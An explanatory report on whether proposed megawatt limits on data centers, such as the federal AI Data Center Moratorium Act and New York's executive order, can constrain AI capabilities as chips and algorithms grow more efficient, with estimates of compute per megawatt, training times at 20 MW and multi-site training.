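# Can limits on data center power bound AI capabilities as algorithms get more efficient?

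## What a limit on data center power is meant to do

A data center is one or more buildings that house computers and their cooling and electrical equipment. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic develop and operate their artificial intelligence (AI) models in the largest ones. In 2026 members of the US Congress and of several state legislatures proposed to halt new data centers above a set electrical load, and New York's governor ordered such a halt. Much of the support comes from people worried about electricity bills, water and noise. Some of the sponsors also want to slow AI itself, and limiting electricity gives them a way to influence it because every step of building and using a model consumes power.

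How much a limit on data center power constrains AI depends on how much capability developers can get from a given amount of electricity. Developers keep getting more, because each generation of chips does more computation per watt and researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less computation. A power limit doesn't directly restrict either kind of progress.

### Electricity, computation and AI models

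Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over a period. A data center that draws 20 megawatts (MW), or 20 million watts, around the clock uses about 175,000 megawatt-hours of energy in a year. The proposed limits are in megawatts, so they restrict how fast a site may use electricity but not for how long. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) compares the electricity consumption of a typical AI-focused data center to that of 100,000 households. An American household averages about 1.2 kilowatts, which would put the typical site near 120 MW.

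A data center's power can be measured in two ways. IT power is what the computing equipment draws. Facility power also includes cooling and other overhead, and is what the grid connection has to supply. If overhead takes a fifth of the supply, a site with 20 MW of facility power has 16 MW of IT power. An operator who installs more efficient cooling can run more computers without drawing more power from the grid.

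Nearly all the work those computers do for an AI model is arithmetic on numbers in a format called floating point. One such addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Operations per second measure the speed of a chip or a site, and total operations measure the size of a job. The big job is training, in which a developer adjusts a model's numerical parameters, often many billions of them, until the model performs well. The total number of operations this takes is the model's training compute. A developer who wants to spend 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) in 90 days needs a site that sustains about 1.3 × 10^18 operations per second. A site a third as fast can do the same job in nine months.

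Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or carry out tasks. A developer trains a model once but runs inference every time somebody uses it, so the computing needed for inference grows with the number of users and the number of copies running. Much of the same hardware can be used for both training and inference.

### Why regulators reach for watts

Outsiders can detect large electrical loads because a developer has to apply for environmental permits, ask the grid operator for a connection, and put up buildings that commercial satellites can photograph. The law firm Cuddy & Feder puts the typical floor area of a 50 MW data center at 150,000 square feet or more (*New York's First-in-Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Another law firm, Davis Polk, reports that data centers had asked New York's grid operator for nearly 12 gigawatts of connections by July 2026,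 more than 8 of which joined the queue in 2025 (*New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). Officials can also keep a site from opening by withholding the permit or the connection.

A company's computing operations are harder for outsiders to observe than its power use, so governments that regulate by training compute depend on developers to count and report their own. Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is classified as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, which brings extra obligations. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, summarizes the Commission's draft guidelines of July 2025, which set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^23 FLOP and explain when providers must notify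 the authorities.

California's threshold is ten times the European one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Developers of these models must publish a report with each new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it.

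Neither law forbids training a large model. Each requires developers who cross its threshold to disclose information and manage risks. A power threshold, a level in megawatts above which officials ban, cap or regulate a data center, can instead prevent the data center from being built. The European legislators also expected their threshold to become outdated, so they instructed the Commission to amend it when necessary to account for "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

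### The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act

The most far-reaching American proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, announced on March 25, 2026. A moratorium is a temporary legal halt.

The findings in Section 2 are nearly all about AI. The sponsors quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, several executives' predictions of mass job loss, and the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Electricity comes up once, in a passage on a Louisiana data center that will use three times as much as New Orleans.

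Section 3 of the bill defines an "artificial intelligence data center" as buildings and equipment that stand on one site or connected sites and are owned or operated by a single entity or entities under common control. The site must also meet one of two tests. It meets the first if its operator develops or runs AI models there "at scale". The bill sets no numerical threshold for that phrase, so a site of any size might qualify. It meets the second if its rated capacity or peak load is above 20 MW and it either is designed to supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack (a cabinet holding a stack of servers) or has cooling that brings liquid to the components. Conventional server racks typically draw well under 20 kilowatts and racks of AI chips draw several times that, so the second test identifies AI hardware even where the owner denies any AI use.

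From the day the bill is enacted, the building or upgrading of new or existing AI data centers "may not commence or proceed". Half-finished projects would therefore stop, but existing sites could keep running. A plain-language summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), describes the ban as covering construction or upgrading of "all new AI data center projects", which is narrower than the bill's wording. The bill does not define "upgrading". This matters for a limit meant to hold as chips improve, because replacing old chips with better ones gives an operator more computation from the same power supply.

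The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that provide for federal review and approval of AI products before release, for workers to share in the economic gains, and for later data centers that don't raise anyone's electricity bill, harm the environment or take government subsidies, and that create union jobs and have the consent of surrounding communities. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the halt. The sponsors included no procedure for revising the 20 MW figure, perhaps because they present the halt as temporary, but with these conditions it could last for many years.

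The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's energy and water use, emissions, noise, finances and jobs, and could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. The reports would not have to cover chips, computing capacity or training runs, so officials reading them would know how much power a site uses but would have to guess at its operations. Under Section 4, the Secretary of Commerce would ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centers, or for training or deploying AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws.

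Sanders's office wrote in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the bill would slow AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up". Ocasio-Cortez cited surveillance, sexual deepfakes, rising electric bills and the "existential harm" of AI. Opponents answered that a moratorium would give China the lead in AI. Daly reported in March that most lawmakers of both parties had rejected the idea and that the bill was unlikely to advance.

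Its prospects have improved since then, but passage still does not look likely. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. In November the Democrats won both chambers, and voters in ten states approved restrictions on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Two weeks after the election, a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged passage, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has also called for a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026).

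Bills that the present Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends in early January 2027. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects a similar proposal in the new Congress but is unsure how much support it will gain (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). It would become law only if President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centers, signed it or Congress overrode his veto.

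### Other lines in megawatts

Two narrower bills in Congress also use megawatts. The GRID Act, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would keep large new data centers off the public grid and make them find their own power. It limits what a site may take from the grid, but a company with its own generators could build a data center of any size. The GRID Savings Act would make the largest sites pay the grid costs they cause.

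New York is the only state with a statewide data center moratorium in force. Its legislature passed a one-year moratorium on June 4, 2026, for sites with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign that bill, and on July 14 she issued a narrower executive order. The order starts at 50 MW, covers only discretionary permits from the state's environmental agency, and exempts facilities used mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medical care. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the legislature's bill had still not reached Hochul in early December. The law firm Hodgson Russ expects a veto, according to its article *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.*

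Maine came close to becoming the first state to impose a statewide data center moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. She thought the halt would hurt a part of the state in need of an economic boost, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Her veto letter sets out the bill's terms (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026).

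| Measure | Line | Effect above the line | Status, early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (Congress) | Over 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling; any size if AI "at scale" | No building or upgrading until new laws pass | In committee | U.S. Senate |
| GRID Act (Congress) | 20 MW | No grid connection for new sites | Pending | Edwards |
| GRID Savings Act (Congress) | 150 MW | Site pays associated grid costs | Pending | Edwards |
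| Executive Order No. 62 (New York) | 50 MW | State environmental permits on hold | In force | Davis Polk |
| Responsible Data Center Development Act (New York) | 20 MW | No state permits for one year | Awaiting governor's decision | Davis Polk |
| L.D. 307 (Maine) | 20 MW | No state or municipal permits until November 2027 | Vetoed in April 2026 | Office of the Governor of Maine |

Limits stated in megawatts can measure different things. The federal moratorium bill counts the capacity or peak load of a whole site, buildings included, which is closest to facility power. According to Davis Polk's summary, New York's order applies its 50 MW figure to the servers and computing equipment, which, read literally, means IT power.

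Most of the restrictions that have taken effect are municipal, though *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) counted fourteen state legislatures with bills to restrict data centers by July. Campaigners for a national rule argue that local restrictions lead developers to move projects elsewhere. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* (AI Now Institute) gives the example of a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affected the same people's air and water.

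### What it would mean to bound AI

People who hope that a power limit will bound AI may mean any of three outcomes. A ceiling would keep some capabilities out of reach for as long as the limit lasts. The sponsors come near this idea in their findings, where they cite a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists agree that it is safe. A delay would make the same capabilities arrive later, which is the aim the senator's office stated. A limit on copies would restrict how many instances of a model can work at the same time, without limiting what each can do. That number is roughly the operations per second available for inference divided by the operations per second that one copy needs. It matters because a model that can do a skilled person's job has very different effects if companies can run a hundred million copies rather than a thousand.

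The argument from watts to capability has several steps, and a formula shows where each one could fail. Let P be the IT power available for training, h the hardware efficiency (operations per second for each watt), and T the length of the training run in seconds. Training compute is then P × h × T. Let a be the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year, meaning how many times less training compute a given capability needs now than it did then. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain:

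E = P × h × T × a

A power threshold limits only how much power a data center draws. If hardware efficiency and algorithmic efficiency both double while power and running time stay fixed, effective compute quadruples. The conclusion that a limit on megawatts bounds what AI can do depends on five premises.

1. A limit on watts limits operations per second. This holds for any given generation of chips, and it weakens as h rises.
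2. A limit on operations per second limits training compute. Developers could train for longer, so the premise relies on their unwillingness to wait.
3. A limit on training compute limits effective compute. Better methods must not make up the difference, perhaps because finding them takes large experiments that the limit also prevents.
4. A limit on effective compute limits capability. Developers must have no other good way to improve a model, such as giving it more computation each time it answers a question.
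5. Firms cannot route around the line, whether by using sites that already exist, building smaller ones, moving abroad or designing a site to fall outside the legal definition.

A permanent ceiling on capability requires the most from this chain of premises. With P and T fixed, effective compute still grows as fast as h × a, so the ceiling holds only if that product eventually stops growing or capability stops increasing with it. A delay requires only that P would otherwise have grown and that firms cannot fully replace the lost growth. A limit on the number of copies does not depend on the second, third or fourth premise, but it allows more copies whenever chips improve or each copy needs less compute to run.

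## How much computation a megawatt provides

A limit on watts can bound AI only if it limits how many operations per second a site performs, and if that limits how many operations go into training a model. The earlier formula for training compute, with utilization added, connects these quantities:

training compute = IT power × operations per joule × utilization × time

Hardware efficiency is the number of operations a chip performs per joule. This equals operations per second per watt, because a watt is one joule per second. Utilization is the fraction of the chips' top speed that a training run reaches. A power threshold fixes IT power but not hardware efficiency or utilization, which depend on developers and chipmakers.

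### The four factors

Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI computing, estimates a data center's total power as 2.5 times the power of its AI chips, so the chips use about 40 percent of the electricity. Cooling, networking, power distribution and other equipment use the rest. At the end of November 2026 the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database had 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. At that ratio a 20 MW grid connection supports about 15 MW of computing equipment, of which about 8 MW goes to AI chips. Better cooling helps only a little, since cutting the ratio from 1.4 to 1.2 would give an operator a sixth more IT power.

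Operations per joule depend on the chip and on the number format, because arithmetic on numbers stored in fewer bits takes less energy. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is the usual yardstick, performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The H100-equivalent in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses the 8-bit figure. Developers have done most large training runs in 16 bits, so a site's 8-bit speed must be halved for comparison with those runs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its 2024 model V3 mainly in 8-bit numbers. Using 8 bits instead of 16 doubles the operations a given power supply can deliver, although each operation is less precise and contributes somewhat less to the result.

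Utilization falls short of 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because hardware fails during a long run. GPT-4's training gives a rough estimate of utilization. It took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, and lasted 90 to 100 days, according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. By most outside accounts, OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. At peak speed, they would have done about 6 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit numbers in that time, so utilization was about a third. Lee estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 such runs a month in late 2025, or about half of the site's peak 16-bit speed. A value of 40 percent lies between these two estimates.

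A limit on megawatts does not limit how long a training run lasts, so a year-long run gets about four times the compute of a 90-day run at the same power. A law would have to limit megawatt-hours to prevent that. Operators could also get some more compute from their present capacity, because the average site in Epoch AI's database draws 60 to 80 percent of the power it could and loses the rest to idle time and maintenance.

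### How outsiders estimate a site's power and chips

Few companies publish the IT power of their data centers, so most public figures are outside estimates. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat that the cooling system must remove, so Epoch AI's analysts identify chillers and cooling towers in satellite images and estimate IT power from their cooling capacity. When they know the number and type of chips at a site, they multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes this second method as more reliable but harder to apply. About 80 percent of Epoch's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power.

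Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, is one of the better-documented sites. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing describes three stages that add up to at least 440,000 Nvidia processors of the Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100, and about 830 MW for their servers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) compares this total with two independent calculations, which are close to it at about 850 MW for the cooling equipment and about 900 MW for the power supply. Epoch's figure for all the site's IT power at that stage, not just the servers, is 946 MW.

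The method works less well near the thresholds legislators have proposed. Epoch generally tracks sites that will reach about 100 MW of IT power, with a lower bar outside the United States, and warns that smaller sites are harder to find. Officials enforcing a 20 MW threshold would therefore rely more on permits, utility records and inspections than on satellites.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

The amount of computation a megawatt provides depends heavily on the chips. Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, runs a data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with its own Ascend processors. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the cooling equipment to estimate that its four AI buildings have 286 MW of IT power capacity. They concluded that three of the buildings were running, partly because a satellite image showed the colored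 ghosts that appear over cooling fans when they turn. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates 170 MW for those three buildings, after scaling down their capacity because operators in the area reportedly fill only about 76 percent of their racks.

Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips inside from the buildings' opening dates and Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

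Figures for Colossus 2 from the same period give about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt, both over the summer (1.112 million on 946 MW) and at the end of November (1.475 million on 1,246 MW). The site has grown quickly, and Epoch AI did not update all its pages at once. In early November its power ranking still listed 946 MW, while its *Trends in AI* (2026) already gave 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Dividing the second figure by the first overstates the compute per megawatt by about a third.

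The table compares these sites with three others in Epoch's data. The figures for Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older site in Memphis, come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026).

| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
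| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 810 |
| Colossus 2, summer 2026 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Colossus 2, late November 2026 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Nvidia Blackwell | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |

In the summer, Horinger had 18 percent of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7 percent of its compute. An average chip at Horinger provides about 0.7 H100-equivalents and draws about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power, while an Nvidia Blackwell chip at Colossus 2 provides about 2.5 H100-equivalents and draws about 2.1 kilowatts. The Blackwell chip therefore provides three and a half times the compute for 40 percent more power, which makes it about 2.5 times as efficient.

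Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag to American export controls, which keep it from using the most advanced manufacturing. Epoch AI describes the company as stuck on 5 to 7 nanometer-class processes, whose larger transistors take more energy to switch. Huawei has ample electricity, so power does not limit the Horinger site. Epoch does not expect the site to become more efficient soon, because the next building will probably hold a newer Ascend chip that provides even less 8-bit compute per watt. It projects 141,000 H100-equivalents on 351 MW in early 2028, or about 400 per megawatt.

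The estimate of 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt is uncertain, but less so than the estimate of Horinger's total, which has a wide interval. Cottier and Bye inferred the number of chips from the size of the buildings, so an error in the power would carry over into the chip count and largely cancel in the ratio. A limit on power also limits operations per second, as long as the chips stay the same. A limit of 20 MW would allow an operator about 9,500 H100-equivalents with Huawei's chips and about 23,600 with Nvidia's.

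### How fast hardware efficiency rises

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled about every two years. The H100 reached 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule in 16-bit numbers, and the most efficient chip at the time, Meta's MTIA, reached 2.1 × 10^12. These figures count only the chip's own power use. Colossus 2 performs about 1.2 × 10^12 operations per joule of IT power, because that power also feeds the processors, memory and networking around the chips.

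The records for single sites in 2026 give a similar rate of growth in compute per watt. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, found that the compute of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power had doubled every ten months, which is growth of 2.3 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 1.4 times a year.

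This check is weaker than it looks. Cottier's range for the growth in compute is 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, so the same division could give anything from no gain to more than a doubling. Epoch also infers the compute of most sites from their power and the chips it believes they contain, so the ratio already depends on its assumptions about chips. The 45 percent difference in compute per megawatt between Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 is better evidence, since SpaceXAI has disclosed many of the chips at both, though Colossus 1 already contains some Blackwell chips. The gain also comes in steps. Colossus 2 provided 1,160 H100-equivalents per megawatt when its first phase opened in October 2025 and barely more after it had quadrupled in size, because SpaceXAI kept installing the same generation of chips.

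An operator under a power limit can benefit from each improvement in chip efficiency by replacing old chips with new ones. If SpaceXAI refitted Colossus 1 with the chips in Colossus 2, its 340 MW would support about 400,000 H100-equivalents, up from 276,000. If computation per megawatt grew 40 percent a year, a continually refitted 20 MW site would have five times its present compute after five years and 29 times after ten, equal to a present-day site of about 580 MW. The cost would not deter a large developer. Epoch puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at about $38 million per megawatt, or about $760 million for 20 MW, and a refit would cost less because it reuses the buildings. The moratorium bill in Congress would allow this growth at existing sites unless courts interpreted "upgrading", which the bill does not define, to include replacing servers.

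Physics will eventually stop this growth. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for computing, since erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for a 16-bit operation, which is hundreds of millions of times more. Practical chips cannot get near the minimum because an operation involves thousands of bits, transistors need a margin to switch reliably, and wires and leakage also consume energy. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu accounted for these losses and estimated a limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current chips. The limit is roughly 200 times the efficiency of the processors of that time, measured on 4-bit numbers. If efficiency grew 40 percent a year, chips would reach it in about 16 years, near the end of the 2030s. Progress would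 probably slow before then, and a different technology could go further. Twenty megawatts of chips at the limit would do the work of 4,000 MW of 2023 chips.

### Twenty megawatts for 90 days and for a year

We can apply the formula to the 20 MW threshold in the federal bill. Suppose a site has 20 MW of IT power, Blackwell chips that deliver 1.2 × 10^12 operations per joule, and 40 percent utilization. It sustains about 9.3 × 10^18 operations per second, which adds up to 7 × 10^25 operations over 90 days and 2.9 × 10^26 over a year.

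The year's total would fall to 2.4 × 10^26 if utilization were a third and rise to 3.7 × 10^26 if it were half. If the 20 MW were facility power, about 15 MW would be available for computers and the total would be 2.3 × 10^26. Training in 8-bit numbers would double the total. In every case, a year's run comes to a few times 10^26.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 25,000 A100 chips. At 400 watts each, the chips drew 10 MW, which implies 19 MW of IT power and 25 MW for the whole facility, so the system was almost exactly at the proposed threshold. Four years later, the same power over about the same time would yield three to four times the training compute, about what an improvement of 40 percent a year would produce.

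The next table gives the time that the 20 MW site would need to reach some larger totals.

| Amount of training compute | FLOP | Time at 20 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for systemic risk in the European AI Act | 10^25 | 12 days |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 25 days |
| Threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 | 4 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 20 months |
| All of Colossus 2 for 90 days | 4.5 × 10^27 | 15 years |

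A developer limited to 20 MW could now train a model with 10^26 operations in about four months. According to Epoch AI's forecast of how many models will cross various computation thresholds, no model in its data had passed 10^26 until Grok 3 in February 2025. Grok 3 used about 4.6 × 10^26 by Epoch's estimate, which would take the same site about 19 months. A 20 MW limit would therefore make a model on the scale of early 2025 slow to train but would not rule it out. Epoch AI reports that the largest training run with a public estimate in mid-2026 was still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

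Recent models would take a 20 MW site even longer to train. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* uses Epoch's data to put the largest training runs at over 100 MW, about twenty times the power for GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, appears to have needed more. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The chips were Blackwells, and 100,000 of them draw about 217 MW at Colossus 2. A 20 MW site with the same chips would take about eleven times as long, or two years and eight months if the original run lasted 90 days.

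### How long a developer will wait

Developers limited to a fixed number of operations per second can still increase training compute by training for longer, so the limit's effect on training compute depends on how long they are willing to train. Developers have been lengthening their runs even without a power limit. Epoch AI found that longer runs had provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and its 2030 forecast assumes runs of between two and nine months.

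A developer planning a long run can sometimes finish sooner by waiting for better chips. Suppose a job would take L years on today's chips, and chips improve by 40 percent a year. A developer who waits t years and then refits the site finishes after t + L/1.4^t years. Waiting one year lengthens a two-year job to 2.4 years but shortens a five-year job to 4.6. Some wait saves time if the job would take more than 1/ln(1.4) years, or about three years, on today's chips. Training methods also improve during the wait, which makes long runs less attractive than this calculation suggests.

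Competition shortens training runs further, because a company that takes a year to train a model its rival can train in three months releases it nine months later, when customers may have moved on. A limit that slowed every developer equally would remove much of that pressure, and runs of a year or more could become normal. But the limits proposed so far would not affect developers equally, since companies that already own large sites could keep using them and might combine several for one run.

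Growth rates give a sense of how much a binding power limit would slow training compute. Compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* attributes this to more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Chip efficiency contributes a factor of 1.4 a year. The power used for frontier training was doubling annually as of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Longer runs account for a third of the fivefold growth, counted in doublings, which is a factor of about 1.7 a year. Together, the three factors give growth of 4.8 times a year, close to the observed rate, although the estimates cover somewhat different periods.

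If a limit froze the power available to every frontier developer, the factor of two would disappear and training compute would grow about 2.4 times a year. That pace could not last, because runs that lengthen by 1.7 times a year go from three months to a year in less than three years. Once developers stopped lengthening runs, growth would come only from better chips and would fall to 1.4 times a year. A tenfold increase in training compute would then take about seven years, compared with less than a year and a half at the pace since 2020.

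## Existing sites, small sites and sites abroad

Training compute would grow that slowly only if a limit froze the data center power of every frontier developer. No current proposal would do so, because each one leaves some computing capacity unrestricted. The amount depends on what a government chooses to limit.

A freeze on new construction temporarily stops companies from building more data centers. A cap on each site lets them build any number, as long as each stays below a power threshold. A national cap limits the combined power of a country's AI data centers, and a world cap does the same for all countries together. A law can combine several of these limits, as the federal moratorium bill does with its freeze and 20 MW threshold.

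| Limit | What companies could still use |
|---|---|
| Freeze on new construction | All existing sites, about 50 gigawatts (GW) worldwide |
| Cap on each site | Any number of smaller sites, linked by fiber |
| National cap | Sites abroad, which use over half the world's data center electricity if the country is the United States |
| World cap | Sites that inspectors miss, and the extra compute from better chips |

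### What a freeze leaves running

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW of facility power, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The figure is a maximum because chips often draw less than their rated power and some had not yet been installed.

Two rough calculations bring the figure up to date. The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chips' performance per watt grows about 1.4 times a year, so the power that new chips need grows about 1.8 times. If total power has grown at the same pace, it was about 50 GW in early December 2026. Separately, Epoch's database of data centers lists 20.4 GW of facility power. In September, Epoch estimated that the database covered 44 percent of the world's AI compute, which implies a total of about 46 GW.

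A freeze would leave all of this running. A training run on 100,000 Blackwell chips, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's, needs roughly 280 MW at the grid connection, so 50 GW could support about 175 such runs at once if companies used it for nothing else. They use most of it to serve customers and run experiments. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A developer could therefore keep enlarging its biggest runs during a freeze by cutting back on other work. In 90 days, Colossus 2 alone could perform nine times the computation used to train Grok 4, an increase that takes about sixteen months at the recent pace of growth.

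### How long a freeze would delay new models

A one-year freeze would probably delay frontier models by several months. If training power stayed constant, longer runs and better chips would still raise training compute about 2.4 times, instead of the usual fivefold. Developers normally achieve 2.4-fold growth in six and a half months, so they would end the year five and a half months behind. If the freeze also kept them from replacing chips, they would be about eight months behind. They would make up some of the delay afterwards, since they could spend the year arranging chips, generators and grid connections for the sites they planned to build next.

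A longer freeze would set developers back further. After three years, they would be about a year and a half behind if training runs grew from three months to a year and no further. The federal bill has no end date, so the one-year estimate understates the delay it could cause.

The effect would also vary between companies. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A freeze throughout 2025 would have left it with a third of that power unless it had rented capacity from others. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, for example, as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A freeze would strengthen their position as suppliers of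 rented capacity. They could also switch ordinary servers to AI where the law allowed it. The research firm Gartner expects AI servers to use only 31 percent of data center electricity in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*.

The effect of a freeze depends on whether it stops construction or only new permits. Companies take less than two years to turn empty land into a working AI data center, so a one-year halt to permits, like New York's, might not reduce capacity until the year after it ends. A halt to construction takes effect at once. In April 2026, Stargate, OpenAI's program of giant data centers, had 0.3 GW running in Texas and six more American sites under construction, according to Epoch AI. A permit freeze would have spared most of those projects, while the federal bill would have stopped them all.

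### Training one model at many sites

A cap on each site restricts training only if a developer has to train a model in one place, and developers already train models across several sites. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* reports that Google trained its first Gemini models this way and that OpenAI has confirmed using more than one computing cluster for GPT-4.5. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that Microsoft has connected its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager describes the arrangement as "a network of sites" working on a single job.

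The simplest way to divide training among sites is to split the data. Every site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of each batch of training text. It then calculates the gradient, a set of numbers that indicates how each parameter should change. The sites exchange gradients, average them, and make the same change to every copy before starting the next batch.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* tests this method on a hypothetical 10 GW training run. The design places 23 data centers beside American gas plants with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity and connects them with 4,800 km of fiber. Together the sites would do 5 × 10^28 operations in about 100 days, a hundred times the training compute of Grok 4. Each batch would take about five seconds to process, so the sites would have to exchange gradients within a quarter of a second to keep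 the run from lengthening by more than 5 percent. A signal covers 4,800 km of fiber in 24 milliseconds, so distance is a smaller problem than the volume of data. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and exchanging its gradients in time takes links of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second, thirty times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would still cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the buildings.

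Those sites are far larger than the proposed thresholds. The smallest, at 300 MW, has network ports for about 44 petabits per second. A 20 MW site with the same equipment would have ports for about 3, too little for even one of the links, so a developer could not spread this run over five hundred such sites by the same method. For a smaller model with 2 trillion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the links would have to carry only about 0.17 petabits per second, which 20 MW sites could manage.

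Developers can also have the sites exchange updates less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, which can run into the hundreds.
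3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones and sends the difference, often rounded to a few bits per parameter.
4. A coordinating computer averages the differences, updates the shared model and sends it back to the sites for the next round.

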